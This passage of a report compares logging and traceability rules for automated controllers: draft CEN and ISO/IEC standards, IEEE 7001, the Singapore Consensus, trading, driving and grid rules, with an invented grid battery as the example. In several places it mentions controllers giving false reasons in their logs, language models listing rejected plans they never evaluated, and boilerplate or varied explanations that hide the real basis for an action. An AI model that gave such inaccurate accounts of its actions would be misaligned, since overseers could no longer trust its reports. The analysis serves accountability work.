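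CEN's draft European standard prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, entered public enquiry in May 2026. It is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply. The draft defines traceability as the ability to trace an AI system and its history. For Article 12, it adds that logs must allow someone to reconstruct enough of how the system functioned to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

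The battery could pass this test even if its record gave a false reason for the action. If the log shows that version 12 received a load of 46 MW and a line limit of 40 MW and returned 6 MW, an inspector can verify the version and its use, even if the log also gives the false reason "evening prices were high".

Controllers that keep learning are harder to trace. Luo and colleagues' chiller controller retrained itself every day, so "the version placed on the market" may describe only its first day. The draft treats a change as a substantial modification only if the provider had not planned for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the system's purpose. Planned retraining might therefore be acceptable, but the log would have to identify each day's weights.

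The draft also defines levels of traceability, and the provider chooses one that suits the system's purpose. The provider then checks the hazardous situations it has identified against a table that sets extra requirements based on their characteristics. If a harm would be irreversible, for example, the provider has to keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. Suppose repeated small overloads weaken a cable that fails two years later and cuts off a hospital. If the provider kept logs for only six months, investigators would have no records of the overloads.

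The draft's definition of harm covers injury to people's health and interference with their fundamental rights. Damage to property or infrastructure counts only when it can lead to one of these. The hospital's power cut would qualify, but a burnt-out inverter that affects only the battery's owner would not. The owner and insurer would still want records of it.

### An expected change that doesn't happen

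CEN's draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and a note adds that an expected change that fails to occur is also an event. If the controller commands the battery to go from 5.9 to 6.0 MW and the battery stays at 5.9, a recorder that stores only changes would store nothing, although an engineer would want to know about the failure.

To detect such an event, the software in practice has to store the expected change and its deadline before the result arrives. The note doesn't require a prediction for every command, since a provider could monitor only a few important changes. The draft also gives changes in a system's prediction accuracy as an example of an event, and software can detect those only by comparing stored predictions with later readings.

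### The international logging standard

ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI system logging, had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. StandICT.eu, a website that catalogs technology standards, also lists it as a final draft, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the German version as a project. The details below come from the earlier draft that ISO/IEC circulated for voting in November 2025, so the final wording may differ.

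That draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), requires organisations to consider risk when they decide which events to detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. The log must include relevant inputs and outputs often enough to manage the risk, as far as is technically feasible. A system might log more often during a cyberattack. The battery's controller could keep every record while the line is near its limit and fewer overnight.

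The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. A battery controller with cheap data storage can avoid this problem by logging everything. The makers of a controller that acts 1,000 times a second have more reason to log selectively, and the draft requires them to justify their choice in the technical documentation. They must also explain the accuracy of the timestamps, the limits of memory and processing power, and what the system does if the log's memory overflows.

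Logs "can include" decisions and outputs but don't have to. The VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises the information that the draft's later clauses call for. Much of it concerns errors: the error code, its severity, the failed operation, any retries or fallback, and the steps to recovery. The definition of an error covers any discrepancy between a computed or measured value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. Whether the battery's 40.6 MW reading is an error depends on how strictly the owner reads this definition. The load forecast was wrong by that definition, but the software ran without a fault.

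The draft uses "controller" to mean an authorised person or outside agent that takes control of the AI system. In the battery's case, that would be the shift operator who switches it to manual, not the software that sends 6 MW.

According to the VDE, organisations should keep logs for a long time only if regulations or other laws require it. They must set rules for who may read, write or delete entries. An outside party needs permission and must be able to guarantee that it will store the data securely and delete it once it no longer needs it. If the grid company holds a copy of the battery's records to protect against tampering, the contract should therefore state how long the company needs them.

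### Standards for explanations

Two other standards deal with explanations more directly. IEEE 7001, which the engineers' association IEEE approved in 2021 and published in 2022, defines levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate scales for groups such as users and accident investigators. At a middle level for users, someone can ask the system why it has just done something, and at the next level, what it would do in a given situation. For the battery, that second question could be "what would you deliver if the line limit were 41 MW?", the same test that exposed the false reason about evening prices. Whoever specifies the system chooses the level.

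ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes methods for making AI systems explainable to different groups of people. It can help an engineer choose between methods like those described earlier, but a regulator would need a separate rule to require any of them.

### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, recommends more than the EU's logging article requires. Under its auditability principle, developers of AI agents should log inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. The traces should show how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information affected its decision. Developers should also let users inspect what an agent did for them.

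The rejected plans, such as 2 MW for the battery, provide the alternative needed for a contrastive explanation. But a language model can list a rejected plan that it never really evaluated, so the log should mark rejected plans as the agent's own statements.

The Consensus is guidance, not law. It makes current law sound stricter than it is by describing regulators and standards bodies as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. Of these properties, Article 12 explicitly requires only automatic logging. The industry examples are also more cautious. In its approach to agents, Google includes intermediate reasoning steps only where feasible, and warns that logs can become targets because they may contain sensitive data.

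### Trading records

Financial rules are much more specific about individual actions. The EU's financial markets directive, MiFID II, requires high-frequency trading firms to keep accurate, time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancellations, and to give them to the authority on request. A 2017 regulation on algorithmic trading requires firms to keep these records for five years. The records include a code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, but the code doesn't show why the decision was made.

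The authority can also ask a firm to describe its strategies and the limits on its trading systems. Unlike an action record, this arrangement puts the limits in a separate document, so an investigator has to work out how close each order came to them.

In the US, the Consolidated Audit Trail tracks each order from receipt or origin, through any routing or changes, to cancellation or execution. The SEC and the industry's self-regulatory bodies can use it to reconstruct activity across markets. Brokers must also keep their own records of customer orders for at least three years. The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to have risk controls and keep a written description of them. Knight Capital's losses showed that such a description is not evidence that a limit applied to a particular order.

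### Automated driving

UN Regulation No. 157, which has applied since 2021 to cars that keep their lane automatically, requires a data storage system for automated driving. The system records events such as switching the automation on or off, a request that the driver take over, an emergency manoeuvre and a detected collision. Each entry has a date and time and, where appropriate, a reason from a fixed list. For example, a takeover request might result from a system failure or an unavailable driver.

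The list makes these reasons easy to check, because each refers to something the car detected. But they explain changes in who is driving, not ordinary control actions. If the car brakes gently for no obvious reason, the storage system need not record why. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. National or regional law determines who may access the data. In 2026 the UN adopted broader rules for automated driving, which also cover data storage.

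### Power grids and industrial control

Grid rules mainly require records of what happened. In North America, the reliability standard PRC-002 requires owners of selected equipment to record breaker operations, faults and slower disturbances. The owners must keep the data retrievable for ten days and provide it to the grid's reliability bodies on request. The recorders for slower disturbances store at least 30 values a second, or three for each action of the invented battery. Investigators could use these values to see whether the power changed, but would need the controller's log to find out why. A separate standard, PRC-028, covers solar farms, batteries and other equipment that connects through inverters.

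The EU's 2016 connection code requires larger generators to have equipment that records voltage, frequency, active power and reactive power. The code excludes storage other than pumped hydro, so any similar duty on a grid battery has to come from national rules or the battery's contract. NESO's reporting format is one such contractual arrangement and, like the EU code's list, it doesn't include the reason for an action.

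Official guidance on industrial control is more general. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It calls for governance, human oversight and failsafes when operators add AI to physical equipment. Action records would help an operator show that these measures worked, but such guidance doesn't list the fields an inspector could require in them.

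### Should the law require a reason for every action?

The main argument for requiring reasons for automated decisions is accountability. The European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that people can't challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they don't know why a system made them, and that the companies using such systems may escape scrutiny. Its examples include decisions about credit, insurance and jobs, each of which concerns one person, who can contest it. Nobody can contest a battery command that lasts a tenth of a second, but the argument about scrutiny applies just as well, because the battery's owner benefits from trading and the grid company bears some of the risk.

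Opponents object to the burden, and the ISO/IEC draft acknowledges that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down. The size of the burden depends on what the law means by a reason. The software that Naagarajan and colleagues tested took 8.3 seconds per explanation, so it would need 83 days to explain one day of battery actions in prose. Storing the binding limit and its multiplier takes a few bytes per action. A law that accepted stored numbers, with prose on request, would avoid most of the computation, although engineers would still have to design and test the record.

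Secrecy is a stronger objection to disclosing reasons in trading than on the grid. The reason for an order can reveal the firm's strategy, and a competitor who obtained a day's reasons might be able to copy it. A battery's limits are less sensitive, though its price forecasts may not be. Giving reasons only to an authority reduces the problem but gives thieves a valuable target. The owner could instead keep the reasons, give the authority only their hashes, and disclose individual records during an investigation.

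More informative reasons can also reveal more private information. "Heating reduced because the house is empty until 17:00" explains more than "heating reduced", but a burglar who read it would know when the house was empty. The ISO/IEC draft allows organisations to limit what they log for privacy reasons, but requires them to justify the limits. A home heat pump's record could include the lower temperature limit in force without explaining that the family was out.

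The most difficult objection to compulsory explanations is that they can become formulaic. A controller could write "Discharged to maintain safe operation" in all 864,000 of the battery's daily records, which would comply with a rule requiring a sentence of explanation but give an investigator no useful information. A language model could vary the wording every time, making the problem harder to spot.

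Standard wording can still be useful when each phrase corresponds to an event that someone can check, as the driving rule's fixed reasons do. A rule for controllers could likewise require the binding limit, the alternative action and the data needed to recompute both. Like the reason field described earlier, it would have to accept "not available" from a learned controller, along with the controller's inputs and version. Regulators would have to decide separately whether to let controllers without available reasons run critical equipment at all, and that decision should depend on how well other safeguards limit the damage.

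### The five parts compared

The table compares the recording provisions of the laws and guidance described above. It omits the two draft logging standards, whose wording can still change. A dash means the provisions described don't mention that part, although another law or a contract may require it.

| Rule | Reason | Permitting limit | Expected outcome | Realised result | Measurement method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
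| EU AI Act, Article 12 | – | – | – | – | – |
| EU high-frequency trading | Identity of the person or algorithm | On request, separately from the orders | – | Executed and cancelled orders | Timestamps, under the clock rule |
| US broker and order records | – | Written description of risk controls | – | Executions and cancellations | Timestamps |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | From a fixed list, for certain events | – | – | Certain events, such as collisions | Timestamps |
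| North American grid standard PRC-002 | – | – | – | Measured behaviour of the grid | Recording rates |
| Singapore Consensus (guidance) | Reasoning traces and rejected plans | – | – | Outcomes | – |

Article 12's three purposes may call for any of the five parts in a particular system, so the dashes for Article 12 don't mean that a provider can leave everything out. The column for the expected outcome is empty for all six rules, but six rules are too few to conclude that no law requires a forecast. CEN's draft comes close to requiring one, because it counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event.
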